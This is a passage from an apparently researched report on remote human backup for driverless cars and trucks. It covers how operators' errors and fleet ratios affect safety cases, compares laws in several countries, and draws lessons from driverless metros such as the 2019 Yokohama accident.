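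It is unclear whether Waymo does so. In its account of two outside audits, Waymo (2025) writes that its driving system "does not rely solely on" what agents tell it, so it may still rely on them partly. Tesla's letter is harder to interpret. Tesla says it designed its system to drive safely without remote assistance, but also that its remote staff "play a critical part in supporting vehicle safety". Both statements could be true if they refer to different tasks, and a safety case would have to specify which tasks each one covers.

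Aurora's requirement is stricter, but it covers only what happens when no answer comes, and a wrong answer could still cause harm. According to Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report*, a truck stopped by a fault may return to its route once the fault is resolved and a remote specialist clears it. A specialist who clears a truck too early could help send an unsafe vehicle back onto the freeway. The safety case therefore has to include the specialist as a possible cause of harm, even if it gives the specialist no credit for preventing it.

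Remote help can also stop partway through. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that reaches roadworks it cannot handle alone. A remote operator guides it in, and then the connection degrades. The operator can no longer control the car, and the car may be unable to make a proper safe stop because its software was not designed to drive there. The car may therefore be unsafe if it loses the operator inside the roadworks, even though it would have been safe at the entrance with no response.

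Brettin and colleagues consider it almost impossible to guarantee a sufficiently reliable connection. They propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can make an adequate safe stop by itself, using a dedicated system if necessary. The safety case would then depend on that system instead of the mobile network.

### Does the software reject unsafe advice?

Most of the companies that wrote to Markey assured him that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. Motional says its cars won't proceed if they detect an object in the way, and Zoox says its robotaxis will not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality". The Austin school bus incident suggested that vehicles are better at rejecting an unsafe path than a wrong description of the scene.

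A car can check a remote operator's answer only against its own sensors and software, and it often requests help because they haven't settled the question. If the operator says that a traffic light is green, a scan for obstacles can't show that it is red. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes such a case from January 2024, when a Waymo car drove through a red light because a remote operator gave it an incorrect command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, presumably while reacting to the car, though nobody reported an injury.

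Koopman concludes that the safety case for remote assistance is "fundamentally broken", because a remote agent who decides whether a shape is a person or a shadow is making a life-and-death driving decision. His criticism is weaker when the agent suggests a route round a parked lorry, because the car can check the route before and during the manoeuvre.

Waymo says in its letter that the car can refuse any guidance it considers unsafe, but the validation it describes for every software release covers only whether the system refuses unsafe *path suggestions* as designed. A company that tested only paths could greatly overestimate how many wrong answers its software stops. Suppose agents give 100,000 answers a year, of which 1,500 are unsafe paths and 1,500 are false descriptions. If the software rejects 99% of the unsafe paths and 20% of the false descriptions, it will accept 15 unsafe paths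 and 1,200 false descriptions. It would then stop only about 60% of the wrong answers, despite scoring 99% on the path test.

Those errors reduce the credit. If one in 1,000 of the wrong answers that the software accepts leads to a crash, wrong answers cause about 1.2 crashes a year. In the earlier example, staff who succeed 81% of the time would cut ten crashes a year to 1.9. Adding the 1.2 crashes from wrong answers brings the total to 3.1, and the net credit falls from 5.3 to 3.2.

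A company could measure this by feeding wrong answers of each type to its software in simulation. It should also count how often the software refuses good advice. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a commentary on the San Francisco blackout, Bryant Walker Smith speculated that the cars might have rejected everything the agents recommended. Waymo blamed a backlog of requests instead, but the danger he described is real. If a stricter check made the car act on 90% of good answers instead of 99%, the credit in the table would fall from 5.3 to 3.8, before counting any crashes the check prevented.

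Waymo commissioned the testing company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance program. TÜV SÜD spent several days at a remote assistance site and confirmed that Waymo follows the AVSC guidance. It separately checked how Waymo manages its safety case. These audits are good evidence that sound procedures exist and that staff follow them, but Waymo's summary does not report how often agents are wrong or how often the software catches their errors.

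### When waiting is the hazard

A safety case that gives remote staff no credit depends on the vehicle being safe while it waits for help. Smith argues that the vehicle's behavior during that wait also affects its automation level. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, he would class it as Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably more appropriate. At Level 3 a person is part of the fallback, so the safety case would have to show that this person responds reliably.

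By this test, a car's automation level could depend on the length of the queue for a remote operator. A three-second pause at a dark traffic light is unremarkable because human drivers also hesitate there, but a five-minute pause would stand out even if the software were identical. SAE International's definition of the minimal risk condition doesn't resolve this, because a car stopped in its lane can meet it. Smith has spent four years pressing for the definition to include a minimum standard.

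Research supports his concern that a stop can be dangerous. In earlier work, several members of Brettin's team simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection and brakes in a straight line on an urban road with another vehicle following. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe under their assumptions. Sudden braking poses a different danger from waiting at a junction, but stopping does not guarantee an acceptable risk in either case.

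*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked its narrow streets. During severe weather in Austin, several cars pulled over as a safety response but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The reports show that the problem recurs, but they don't show how often a stop leads to harm, which is the number a safety case needs.

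UL 4600 gives an example of such an argument. A company excludes snow from its vehicles' operating conditions, but snow may still fall unexpectedly during a trip. The safety case must therefore show that the vehicle can stop in its lane despite the snow, and that snow is rare enough there for the extra risk to be acceptable. A company could argue the same way about waiting for remote help, as long as it accounts for many cars stopping at once. Smith noticed that some of the robotaxis in the blackout were blocking each other, so the risk from 100 stopped cars may be more than 100 times the risk from one.

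Aurora tries to reduce the risk by having faulty trucks drive, where possible, to a preselected spot on a frontage road just off the highway instead of stopping on a busy shoulder. A city robotaxi at a junction has fewer such places nearby.

For a confirmation request, a company can estimate how long waiting remains worthwhile:

longest useful wait = chance that the check prevents a crash ÷ chance of a crash per minute of waiting

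Suppose one unchecked crossing in 10,000 would cause a crash, and agents would prevent 80% of these crashes. Suppose a car waiting at the junction has a one in 100,000 chance per minute of causing an equally serious crash. Waiting for an agent reduces the overall risk only if the answer comes within eight minutes, or sooner if the car might also block an ambulance. The safety case could set a limit well below eight minutes, after which the car has to clear the junction without an answer.

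### When the fleet ratio changes

Credit for remote staff applies only to the conditions in which the company measured their performance. UL 4600 requires the safety case to assess outside services that materially affect a vehicle's safety. If a company relies on remote staff and assigns each of them more cars, it has changed the system and should revise the case.

Everyday response times may not show the change. Suppose 70 agents are on duty and ordinary requests keep an average of 20 of them busy. If the fleet doubles and the staff stays the same size, an average of 40 are busy, and almost every car still gets an immediate answer. But the control room can now handle only 1.75 times its normal demand, down from 3.5 times. If, as a result, the share of dangerous requests that arrive during an overload rises from 5% to 20%, the credit falls from 4.7 to 3.4.

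Better software can justify a higher fleet ratio. If requests per car halve while the fleet doubles, the total number of requests stays the same. But the remaining requests may take longer to answer and be harder to get right, so the company should measure all five conditions again instead of reusing the old values. It should also rehearse a surge at the new ratio before it adds the cars, since a real one may not come for months.

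The revised case should state how much spare capacity the credit depends on and what the company will do if that capacity runs low. Zoox already has part of such a rule. It monitors its remote staff's workload in real time and, if necessary, brings in more people, moves work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Aurora has a process for keeping its safety case valid when it adds routes or software capabilities or improves its trucks, and a change in the fleet ratio could go through the same kind of review.

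A company that claims no credit for remote answers has less to recalculate, but it still has to check how long its vehicles wait. With fewer staff per vehicle, a stopped truck may wait by the road for an hour instead of ten minutes. If the place where it stopped is at all risky, a longer wait increases the risk.

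## What do laws require of remote human backup?

Laws on driverless vehicles mostly regulate who can work as remote staff and what they must be able to do. Of the rules compared here, only Chinese guidance from 2023 caps the number of vehicles per person. None sets a limit in seconds for responding to a vehicle's request for help.

| Rule | Remote person | Maximum fleet ratio | Time limit for answering the vehicle | Other main demand |
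|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2026 regulations | Trained and licensed assistants or drivers | None | None | Staff must be able to stop the vehicle |
| California's SB 1246, from July 2028 | As above, with remote drivers in the US | None | "Immediately", with no figure | Capacity for the most simultaneous sessions the company plans for |
| Germany | A technical supervisor | None | No figure | A record of approved manoeuvres |
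| United Kingdom | A licensed operating company | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | The company must deal with problems during trips |
| European Union | Only if the vehicle's safety concept uses one | None | None | The remote person may not drive |
| Japan | A supervisor, on board or remote | None | No figure | End the trip if the monitoring equipment fails |
| China's 2023 guidance | A remote safety officer for taxis with no one on board | Three vehicles per person | None | Consent of the city government |

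### California's 2026 regulations

California's DMV adopted its current rules on 28 April 2026. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the rules use SAE International's definitions to separate remote drivers from remote assistants, a change the department made after companies objected to its draft.

Remote drivers face the stricter standards. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each driver to have an individual permit, a licence held for at least three years and a nearly clean driving record. The company must also explain when remote driving may occur and how it will limit fatigue.

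A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence, and training and certification for each type of request. The text does not specify which country must issue the licence, so a Philippine licence appears to qualify. Commercial services must meet the same standards as test fleets.

Both kinds of staff must be able to immobilise a vehicle and bring it to a controlled stop in its current path. The rules do not specify whether they must be able to do so when the vehicle has not asked for help. If they must, Tesla's system, as the company described it to Markey, might not comply, because its operators could not connect to a car whenever they liked.

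California requires a company to describe "the process for determining how many agents are required to be available", but doesn't set a ratio of assistants to cars. The department can therefore question a weak staffing plan, but a company with one assistant per 100 cars could comply if the department accepted its reasoning.

The company must also describe its safety case. For remote assistance, the description must cover what triggers a request, response times, the information the assistant sees, training, and the average and maximum delay on the link. Before commercial deployment, the description may also include the expected fleet size. The listed elements do not include how often staff give wrong answers or how the control room performs when many cars need help at once.

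The DMV could still demand those figures. The law firm Covington points out that the DMV decides whether an application is sufficient, may consult outside experts, and has not defined "unreasonable risk." How demanding the safety case is in practice will therefore depend on the reviewers.

However, a company might be able to cut staff later without review. It must modify its driverless testing permit for seven kinds of change, including new road types and different operating hours. Adding cars also requires a filing, but reducing the number of assistants on duty is not listed under either requirement.

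### Answering a firefighter and answering a car

Since 1 July 2026, companies running light driverless vehicles in California have had to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds. The same limit applies when a police officer or firefighter uses the two-way voice device on the car. Whoever answers must know the vehicle's situation. The company must also have staff who can immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as directed.

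The 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars. Suppose a company has ten people answering the emergency line and 70 answering the cars. During a blackout, cars could wait ten minutes for an answer, and the company would still meet the rule if the ten picked up every emergency call within 30 seconds. A car blocking an ambulance might get help only after someone at the scene noticed it and called the emergency line.

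A separate phone team is still sensible because it would stop a surge in vehicle requests from delaying calls from fire crews, as one did in the San Francisco blackout. But quick phone answers are poor evidence that requests from cars are answered quickly too.

When an official sends the company the location of an emergency exclusion zone, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. This limit covers only sending the instruction, so a stuck car could remain inside much longer. But one message reaches every car, including those that have not detected any danger.

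California also requires monthly reports of immobilised vehicles. Each report must state how long the vehicle was stopped, whether remote assistance tried to move it, whether it blocked emergency services, and whether other cars from the same company were stuck within 50 metres.

The definition is narrow. It covers a driverless vehicle that stops in an active lane, cannot continue, and has to be retrieved or driven by a person at the scene or remotely. Of the 1,593 long stops during the blackout, Waymo counted only 64 in which roadside staff, tow trucks or first responders moved the car. At most 4% of the stops would therefore have met this definition. (The reporting form does offer "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as an outcome, which is hard to reconcile with it.)

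These reports should show when remote help failed to get a car moving, but they won't show how often it succeeded, how long the other cars waited, or how often an agent gave a wrong answer. The stoppage data that the Public Utilities Commission collects partly fill that gap for robotaxis.

### How California dropped its fleet ratio

Senator Dave Cortese's SB 1246 would originally have set a minimum ratio of remote staff to vehicles. The March version required at least one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles at all times, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026). By May, the bill required one for every five.

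For its 3,000 cars in February, Waymo would have needed 1,000 people on duty under the first version's ratio and 600 under the second's, instead of about 70. If only cars on the road counted, the second version would have required roughly 240 to 480 people, based on the earlier estimate of 1,200 to 2,400 working cars.

The evidence for one supervisor per five vehicles came from a study by Bogg and Birrell, summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). Supervisors performed best with five vehicles and could handle up to nine for short periods. With only three, they tended to mistake normal driving for a problem and step in. On this evidence, the original rule of one supervisor per three vehicles could have been worse than one per five.

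But the study tested people who were watching vehicles, while Waymo's agents answer requests from a shared queue. *No Driver, No Oversight?*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese, also confuses the two when it promises to end "one person monitoring dozens of vehicles". The study is a good guide to staffing continuous monitoring, but it can't be used to work out how many cars a pool of agents can serve, or to show that 43 cars per agent is safe.

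In June, the committee recommended removing the ratio. It argued that a number based on today's vehicles would become outdated as the software improved, which is a good reason not to write a permanent figure into a statute. It also suggested waiting to see how companies complied with the 30-second rule, but that is a weaker reason because a company can comply fully and still leave its cars waiting.

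The governor signed the final version of SB 1246 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires a company to have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it identifies in its own planning. Staff must be able to respond immediately to "all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". The only exception is for wider telecommunications failures outside the company's control.

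This duty probably covers requests from vehicles as well as calls from officials, although the wording could be clearer. If so, Waymo's backlog during the blackout would have violated it, because the cars' requests were getting through.

Enforcement is weaker. City and county lawyers can seek up to $5,000 when a company fails to dispatch a technician as required, and up to $10,000 per vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. Neither penalty covers slow remote answers. For those, the law relies on the DMV, which cannot renew a permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

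The legislature also dropped a requirement for public monthly statistics on how often remote staff exercised control. Companies will have to report technicians' response times and how they handled emergencies, but not how long cars waited for an answer. In the same bill, California gave up both the fixed ratio and much of the data it would need to enforce an alternative.

### Germany, the UK, the EU, Japan and China

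Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres it proposes. A 2022 ordinance generally required the supervisor to have an engineering or technician's qualification. The supervisor doesn't have to watch a vehicle continuously, and the Act sets no ratio of vehicles to supervisors.

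Two provisions of the German Act go beyond staffing. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre from the supervisor that would endanger people, and must instead bring itself to a minimal risk condition. The vehicle's keeper must also record the number and times of approved manoeuvres, along with network data such as delay, and give these records to the federal motor transport authority on request. American companies refused to give Markey similar figures. The German rule lets a regulator see such figures without making them public.

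The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company responsible instead of a named individual. It lets the government license operators of vehicles with no user in charge, and these operators are generally responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during a trip. The Act leaves details such as staffing to regulations. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

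Under the Act, a vehicle also does not count as driving itself if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company therefore could not make up for weak software and meet the British test by assigning remote staff to watch every car and brake when needed.

The EU's technical rules for approving automated driving systems, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, are similar. They provide for a remote intervention operator if the vehicle's safety concept includes one, but the operator may not drive, and the automated system must stay in control. Because the regulation covers only vehicle approval, it leaves much of a service's day-to-day operation to national law.

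Japan has required a permit for driverless operation since April 2023. The permit holder must place a supervisor on board or at a remote site with equipment that shows the vehicle and its surroundings. A remote supervisor must check that the equipment is working and end the operation immediately if it isn't. This rule covers a lost link, but it helps only if the vehicle can stop somewhere safe. After a crash, the permit holder must also send someone to the scene.

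China's Ministry of Transport set the clearest ratio in trial guidance issued in late 2023, which required at least one remote safety officer for every three fully automated taxis. These taxis could run with a remote officer instead of one on board if the city government agreed. It is uncertain whether the minimum ratio still applies in late 2026.

China paused new permits nationally in April 2026, after the Wuhan stoppage, and it is unclear whether the pause has formally ended. A draft national standard from June would require vehicles to handle a lost connection by themselves. That requirement addresses the likely cause of the stoppage better than a staffing ratio does.

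### Federal law in the United States

American federal regulators require companies to report crashes and recall unsafe vehicles, but as of spring 2026 they had set no specific standards for remote staff. For nearly a decade, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has encouraged companies to publish safety assessments, but Covington notes that these are voluntary and that the agency does not approve them.

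The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in February 2026, would create a national framework for automated vehicles. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee reviewed in April would have overridden all state and local laws on these vehicles, potentially including California's rules on remote staff. The committee considered it speculative whether Congress would pass the bill, or keep that clause if it did.

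Two proposals from Senator Edward J. Markey would add federal requirements. The AV Safety Data Act, announced in January (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), would make companies report miles travelled, unplanned stoppages and injuries. The stoppage reports would let regulators compare companies outside California. In March, his office also promised a bill on remote assistance, with standards for location, delay, qualifications and reporting. Neither announcement mentions a fleet ratio.

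### Fixed ratios or performance rules?

An inspector can enforce a fixed ratio by counting people and vehicles, without relying on a company's data. The ratio also prevents a company from gradually cutting staff after several quiet years. During the blackout, a rule of one person for every five cars would have required about 166 people for the 829 cars in the affected area alone. At the earlier rough estimate of 42 requests a minute, they could have kept up even if each answer took nearly four minutes.

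The number of cars is a poor measure of remote staff's workload. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) objected that the proposed ratio ignored requests per hour, trip or mile. If each car in one fleet requests help once an hour and each car in another does so once every 20 hours, the same ratio gives the second fleet 20 times as many staff per request. The proposed ratio would also treat remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although a person can steer only one car at a time.

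A performance rule avoids this by regulating the result, such as how long cars wait for an answer, and it remains relevant as software improves. But a badly chosen measure would miss the events that matter most. Suppose a fleet makes a million requests in a month. Agents answer 995,000 in five seconds, but the other 5,000 wait ten minutes during a blackout. The average wait is still about eight seconds, and 99.5% of answers meet a ten-second limit. A useful rule would have to cover waits in the worst hour as well as over the whole month.

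A rule that sets a time limit would also have to cover accuracy, or companies could meet the limit by having agents answer carelessly. Regulators would need request counts, waiting times and error rates. Companies have been reluctant to disclose these, although California already lets them mark trade secrets in their filings as confidential.

The best arrangement may be a default staffing ratio that a company could replace with a performance rule if it reported its waits and errors and passed a surge drill at its planned ratio. A company that kept its data private would have to employ the extra people needed to meet the default. The default number would still be somewhat arbitrary, but companies would have a strong incentive to provide the evidence needed to replace it.

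### Full compliance with nominal fallback

A company can meet California's staffing and response requirements with remote fallback that prevents almost no harm. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, ten remote assistants are on duty. All ten have licences, training and certificates, and the DMV has accepted the company's explanation of why ten are enough. A separate team answers firefighters within 20 seconds, and the company reports every immobilised car.

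The cars request help only after they have stopped somewhere safe. Their dangerous mistakes are ones they do not detect, such as entering a closed lane they have classified as open, so they do not alert the assistants. If the company sent all ten assistants home, passengers would wait longer but crashes would not increase. The human backup is therefore nominal, although it breaks no staffing rule, and it would remain so if the company hired 190 more assistants to reach one for every five cars.

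This is acceptable if the cars are safe without help. It becomes dangerous if the company or the regulator treats the ten assistants as protection against the closed-lane errors. A reviewer could detect this by asking which crashes the assistants are supposed to prevent and how often they have done so.

Qualifications leave a similar gap. The agent who wrongly answered "No" about the Austin school bus could have held every certificate California requires, because a certificate shows that someone passed an assessment, not how often they are right on shift. None of the rules in the table requires a company to report how many planted bad proposals its agents catch, a requirement that would make it much harder to comply in name only.

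## What do driverless metros show about control-room backup?

Unattended train operation, known in the industry as Grade of Automation 4, is metro service that requires no staff on board. The first such lines opened in the early 1980s, so they have a far longer record than robotaxis. They still have control-room staff, who are busy but do very little of the collision prevention.

### Who does what on an unattended line

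The main international standard, the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Railway applications* (2009), lists the basic tasks of running a train and, for each grade of automation, assigns them to staff or to the technical system. At Grade 2, the system keeps trains apart and controls their speed, but a driver still watches for people and obstacles on the track. At Grade 3, the system takes over that job, though an attendant may still work the doors. At Grade 4, the system does everything on the list except deal with emergencies, which the control room handles either alone or with the system.

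Automatic train protection keeps trains apart. Equipment along the track detects where each train is and sends it a speed limit, and a unit on board brakes the train if it exceeds that limit. Railways used this system long before they removed any drivers. Japan's bullet trains, which have drivers, also rely on it, as grape Japan notes. A metro that removes its drivers therefore keeps its main protection against collisions between trains.

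*Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, describes the rest of the work in detail. Platform doors or sensors guard the platform edge, and a train cannot leave until the system confirms that every door is closed, locked and clear. A controller can't overrule this, and the train must stay where it is while something obstructs a door, whatever anyone commands.

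Controllers mostly get involved after a train has stopped. If a train brakes for an obstacle, it may continue only after an authorised person has recorded the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to go on. The same rule applies when the doors repeatedly fail to close, or when someone opens a door between stations. Controllers also deal with technical faults and talk to passengers, who must be able to reach them from every carriage. When a passenger sets off an alarm, the controller's screen automatically shows the relevant camera picture.

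A stalled train may need people on site. The Office of Rail and Road expects operators to have a timed evacuation plan that works at least as well as having staff on board. The operator must either get the train to limp home or make the track safe so that staff can walk to it. Once the passengers are off, staff can drive the train from an onboard console, fetch it with another train, or drive it remotely from the control room at limited speed with a clear view ahead. Some breakdowns can't be fixed remotely. In 2021 an earthquake in Chiba, near Tokyo, pushed the wheels of an automatic rubber-tyred train off their concrete track on a viaduct.

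Controllers still prevent collisions in exceptional cases. After a derailment, either the system or a controller must halt approaching trains, and unattended running must stop wherever staff know that someone is on the track. If a metro removed its controllers, its trains would otherwise still keep their distance from each other. The harm would come from fires, trespassers and passengers stuck in tunnels, and service would gradually stop as one train after another waited for permission to restart. By the removal test, metro control rooms are a real safety layer, but mainly against harms that develop over minutes.

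### From Kobe and Lille to 2,300 kilometres

Kobe's Port Island Line was one of the first automated lines, and Osaka's New Tram followed in March 1981, according to Japan Trains Live. Lille, France, opened its line in 1983. Some operators removed onboard staff gradually. Osaka kept people on board for the first decade. Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line opened with drivers in 1989, switched to automatic running with crew on board in 1992, and ran without crew from 1994.

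Most of the growth is recent. At the end of 2018, 42 cities had 64 fully automated lines totalling 1,026 km, according to *Informe 2018* (2019), in which Barcelona's transport operator, TMB, summarises figures from UITP, the international public transport association. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* cites a later UITP study that put the total at 1,686 km by 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length. About 50 projects then in progress would add another 1,751 km. Railway PRO's *Study* gives a more recent total of over 2,300 km, from the metro operator RATP Dev. An old UITP forecast of 2,200 km by 2025, reported in International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*, was about right if RATP Dev counts lines as UITP does.

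This growth has not tested control rooms the way a growing robotaxi fleet would. A new metro line usually comes with its own controllers, so the number of trains per controller need not change much. Waymo, by contrast, serves many cities from one pool of agents.

### Three dispatchers for 18 trains

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) describes the Yokohama line's control room. In 2019 the line was 10.8 km long and had about 18 five-car trains. Three dispatchers were on duty. One monitored the power supply and other equipment, while the other two watched all the trains and stations on screens. They could stop one train or all of them, and could work the platform gates and loudspeakers remotely. Only three stations had their own staff.

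That makes six trains per dispatcher, or nine if we count only the two dispatchers who watched trains. Waymo had about 43 cars per agent in February 2026. All three figures include idle vehicles. The metro therefore had roughly five to seven times as many control-room staff per vehicle, although its trains depend less on staff to avoid collisions.

The comparison is rough, because the dispatchers also looked after stations and a five-car train holds far more people than a taxi. The report also doesn't say how many dispatchers there were before 1994, so it can't show whether some of the old train crews' work moved into the control room. But the metro clearly did not need a controller for each train. It needed enough people to run the line, and a line needs some of them however few trains are running.

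### Osaka, 1993

On 5 October 1993, a train on Osaka's New Tram failed to stop at its terminus, Suminoekoen, and hit the structure at the end of the line. The New Tram had begun running without staff less than two years earlier. Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers* reports that a malfunction caused the crash and that more than 200 passengers were injured.

Whatever the controllers could see, they would have had very little time to act, because a train that is about to overrun looks normal until the last few seconds. Suppose a train approaches a terminus at 30 km/h and normally begins braking about 35 metres before its stopping point. If it doesn't slow down, it reaches the stopping point about four seconds later. If the track ends ten metres further on and the emergency brakes need about 27 metres to stop the train, someone has about two seconds to notice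 the problem and apply the brakes. These numbers are assumptions, not findings about Osaka, but any plausible numbers would leave a controller little time.

### Yokohama, 2019

The evidence is much better for the Yokohama accident, which also happened at a terminus, Shin-Sugita. At 8:15 pm on 1 June 2019, a train with 25 passengers set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at the end of the track at 25 km/h. Seventeen people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

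The cause was a single broken wire. The train used one wire to set its motors to run outbound and another to set them to run inbound. The outbound wire had been touching the edge of a steel part since the train was built, and vibration slowly wore through its insulation. It broke during an outbound trip that had left Shin-Sugita at 7:15 pm. The motor controller kept its last direction when neither wire carried a signal, so the train finished that trip normally. It then came back inbound, which used the other wire. The fault mattered only when the train had to go outbound again from Shin-Sugita. With no outbound signal, the controller kept the motors set to inbound, and they drove the train towards the buffers.

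Several protections failed to catch this:

- The trackside computer checked which way the train was set to go, but the train answered from a different circuit, the one that selected the driving desk. That circuit correctly read "outbound".
- The train had a detector for backward movement, but it worked only if one of the two direction wires was live.
- Train protection allowed up to 40 km/h at that spot, and the train never went faster than 25.
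- A section of track next to the buffers could trigger an emergency stop, but the train's active antenna was at the far end. The train hit the buffers when the antenna was still 86 mm short of that section.

The dispatchers received no alarm before departure. They first saw that the emergency brake had come on, which happened during the crash. A passenger then called to report that the train had run backwards, and station staff called about injuries. The dispatchers looked at the platform cameras and stopped every train on the line.

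The two people watching the whole line could hardly have acted sooner. The train moved for about eight seconds before it hit the buffers. If it accelerated steadily and its emergency brakes could slow it by an assumed 4.5 km/h per second, the brakes had to come on within about five seconds of the first movement to prevent the crash. In that time, one of the two would have had to look at the right screen, realise that the train was going the wrong way, and send a stop command.

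A driver would have had a much better chance of stopping the train, because someone in the cab would have felt it moving backwards. On the same assumptions, a driver who braked after three seconds would have stopped it in about eight metres, with 16 metres to spare. This is the best argument from the accident against unattended trains. The Japan Transport Safety Board says that crews are expected to notice a train running backwards and stop it, but concludes that an unattended train needs a system to detect this, not someone watching from a distance.

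The wire had been broken for more than half an hour, so there was time to prevent the accident, but nobody knew about the fault. One of the five conditions was not met, because the train sent no request for help. It reported that everything was in order, and a control room with 30 dispatchers would have received the same report.

### Why nobody designed for the broken wire

The operator and the vehicle manufacturer held 32 design meetings, and another 31 meetings included the equipment makers. Nobody at these meetings examined what the motors would do if both direction wires went dead. The operator thought the vehicle manufacturer was responsible for the whole design. The vehicle manufacturer thought each equipment maker was responsible for the safety of its own device. The maker of the motor controller assumed that another circuit would check the direction before sending power, as on ordinary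 trains. Each part had a good record elsewhere, but combining them created the danger.

The company's fixes were all engineering changes, and the safety board's list of them includes no extra dispatchers. The company changed the circuits so that a train cannot depart without a live direction wire, and made the trackside computer read the wires that the motors use. It also changed the software to brake if a train moves when both direction wires are dead. Japan's transport ministry (2019) reviewed the fixes and found that other operators already used similar protections and that their trains would not have moved with the same wire broken.

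After the accident, other operators temporarily posted observers on the platforms where trains began their trips. The ministry's study group agreed on 14 June that the observers could leave, because the operators had shown that their trains would stay still if a wire was broken. Control rooms continued to watch departures more closely until the operators had ruled out other causes of backward running. This seems a sensible use of human monitoring, because it covered one suspected weakness at a few known places and could end when engineers had answered a specific question.

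### Getting people out and trains running again

Staff mattered much more after the crash. The control room contacted the station at 8:17 pm to arrange an ambulance, and station staff boarded the train a minute later. The train's doors no longer lined up with the platform gates, so the staff opened the one gate that faced a usable door. The ambulance crew arrived at 8:30, and all the injured were out by 8:56. Shin-Sugita was one of the line's three staffed stations, so passengers would probably have waited longer for help at most of the others. Even at Shin-Sugita, the company had too few people to record passengers' details, and it later printed contact cards to hand out in an emergency.

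Staff also restored service within days. The trains had driving desks, so the company could put drivers back on board. It ran about 60% of the usual number of trains and made them accelerate more gently. Officials attended the tests for a return to automatic running in late August. Drivers in the cab were therefore the backup for the line's automation for nearly three months.

A large robotaxi company would struggle to supply enough drivers to do this. Yokohama needed drivers for no more than 18 trains at a time. If Waymo had had a similar fault in February 2026, it would have needed 1,200 to 2,400 drivers on duty. It would almost certainly have suspended the service instead, as it later did with its freeway rides.

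### What carries over to roads

Driverless metros show that removing the driver doesn't remove the need for staff. People most often cite them to argue that human oversight must be permanent, since even trains on fixed tracks still have it. But metros don't show that remote staff can make up for weak driving software, because they hardly rely on them for this. A metro's safety case for collisions would be much the same if it assumed that controllers did nothing to keep trains apart.

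| Job | Unattended metro | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Keep vehicles apart | Central signalling and automatic train protection | The car's own software |
| Keep people out of the way | Segregated track, platform doors or sensors | The car's own software |
| Decide whether to restart after an unusual stop | An authorised person, who records the reason | The car, sometimes after an agent answers |
| Reach a stuck vehicle | Staff, once the track is safe | Roadside staff, tow trucks or first responders |

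Metros need so little from their controllers because they have three advantages over road fleets. The first is exclusive track. UITP's *Global Metro Figures* (2025) defines a metro partly by its exclusive right-of-way, and the IEC limits its standard to trains on an exclusive guideway. Metro trains therefore rarely encounter a cone that may close a lane or a child who may be about to step out. Most of the questions that robotaxis send to remote staff would never come up on a metro.

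Central signalling monitors every train with equipment that doesn't depend on how the train's own systems interpret the scene. This protection depends on checking the right signal. In Yokohama, the trackside computer relied on a circuit that had nothing to do with the motors, a flaw the railway could fix by checking a different wire. But if a robotaxi classifies a closed lane as open, there is usually no roadside equipment to detect the error.

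A stopped train is also much safer than a stopped car. When robotaxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan, other vehicles ran into some of them, whereas on a metro the signalling holds the next train back. Stopping a metro train still carries risks, because passengers may be stuck in a hot tunnel or climb down onto the track. The Office of Rail and Road therefore wants operators to avoid leaving people on a stationary train for long, and requires an unauthorised door opening to cut the electrical supply. Even so, a train can usually wait several minutes for a careful decision. A humanoid robot has none of these advantages, and because it stands on two legs, it may fall if it stops moving while carrying something.

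The difference matters for restarts. Waymo's cars made about 162,000 stops in California in the third quarter of 2026 during which they received remote help. If a person had spent five minutes investigating and recording each one, as a metro controller might, Waymo would have needed an average of only about six more people on duty at a time. Waymo could afford the staff, but each car would stand in traffic for those five minutes. The metro procedure would suit only a few restarts, such as those after a stop for a school bus.

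A breakdown that affects many vehicles at once is also easier to handle when the fleet is small. If all 18 trains in Yokohama had stalled together, each dispatcher would have had six to deal with, on one short line with known stations and access points. Based on its staffing two months later, Waymo had about 12 cars per agent in the area affected by the San Francisco blackout. The Office of Rail and Road also requires a prepared plan for a loss of power, and communications with every carriage that keep working throughout the worst foreseeable incident. A robotaxi company could adopt both requirements, since neither depends on rail infrastructure.

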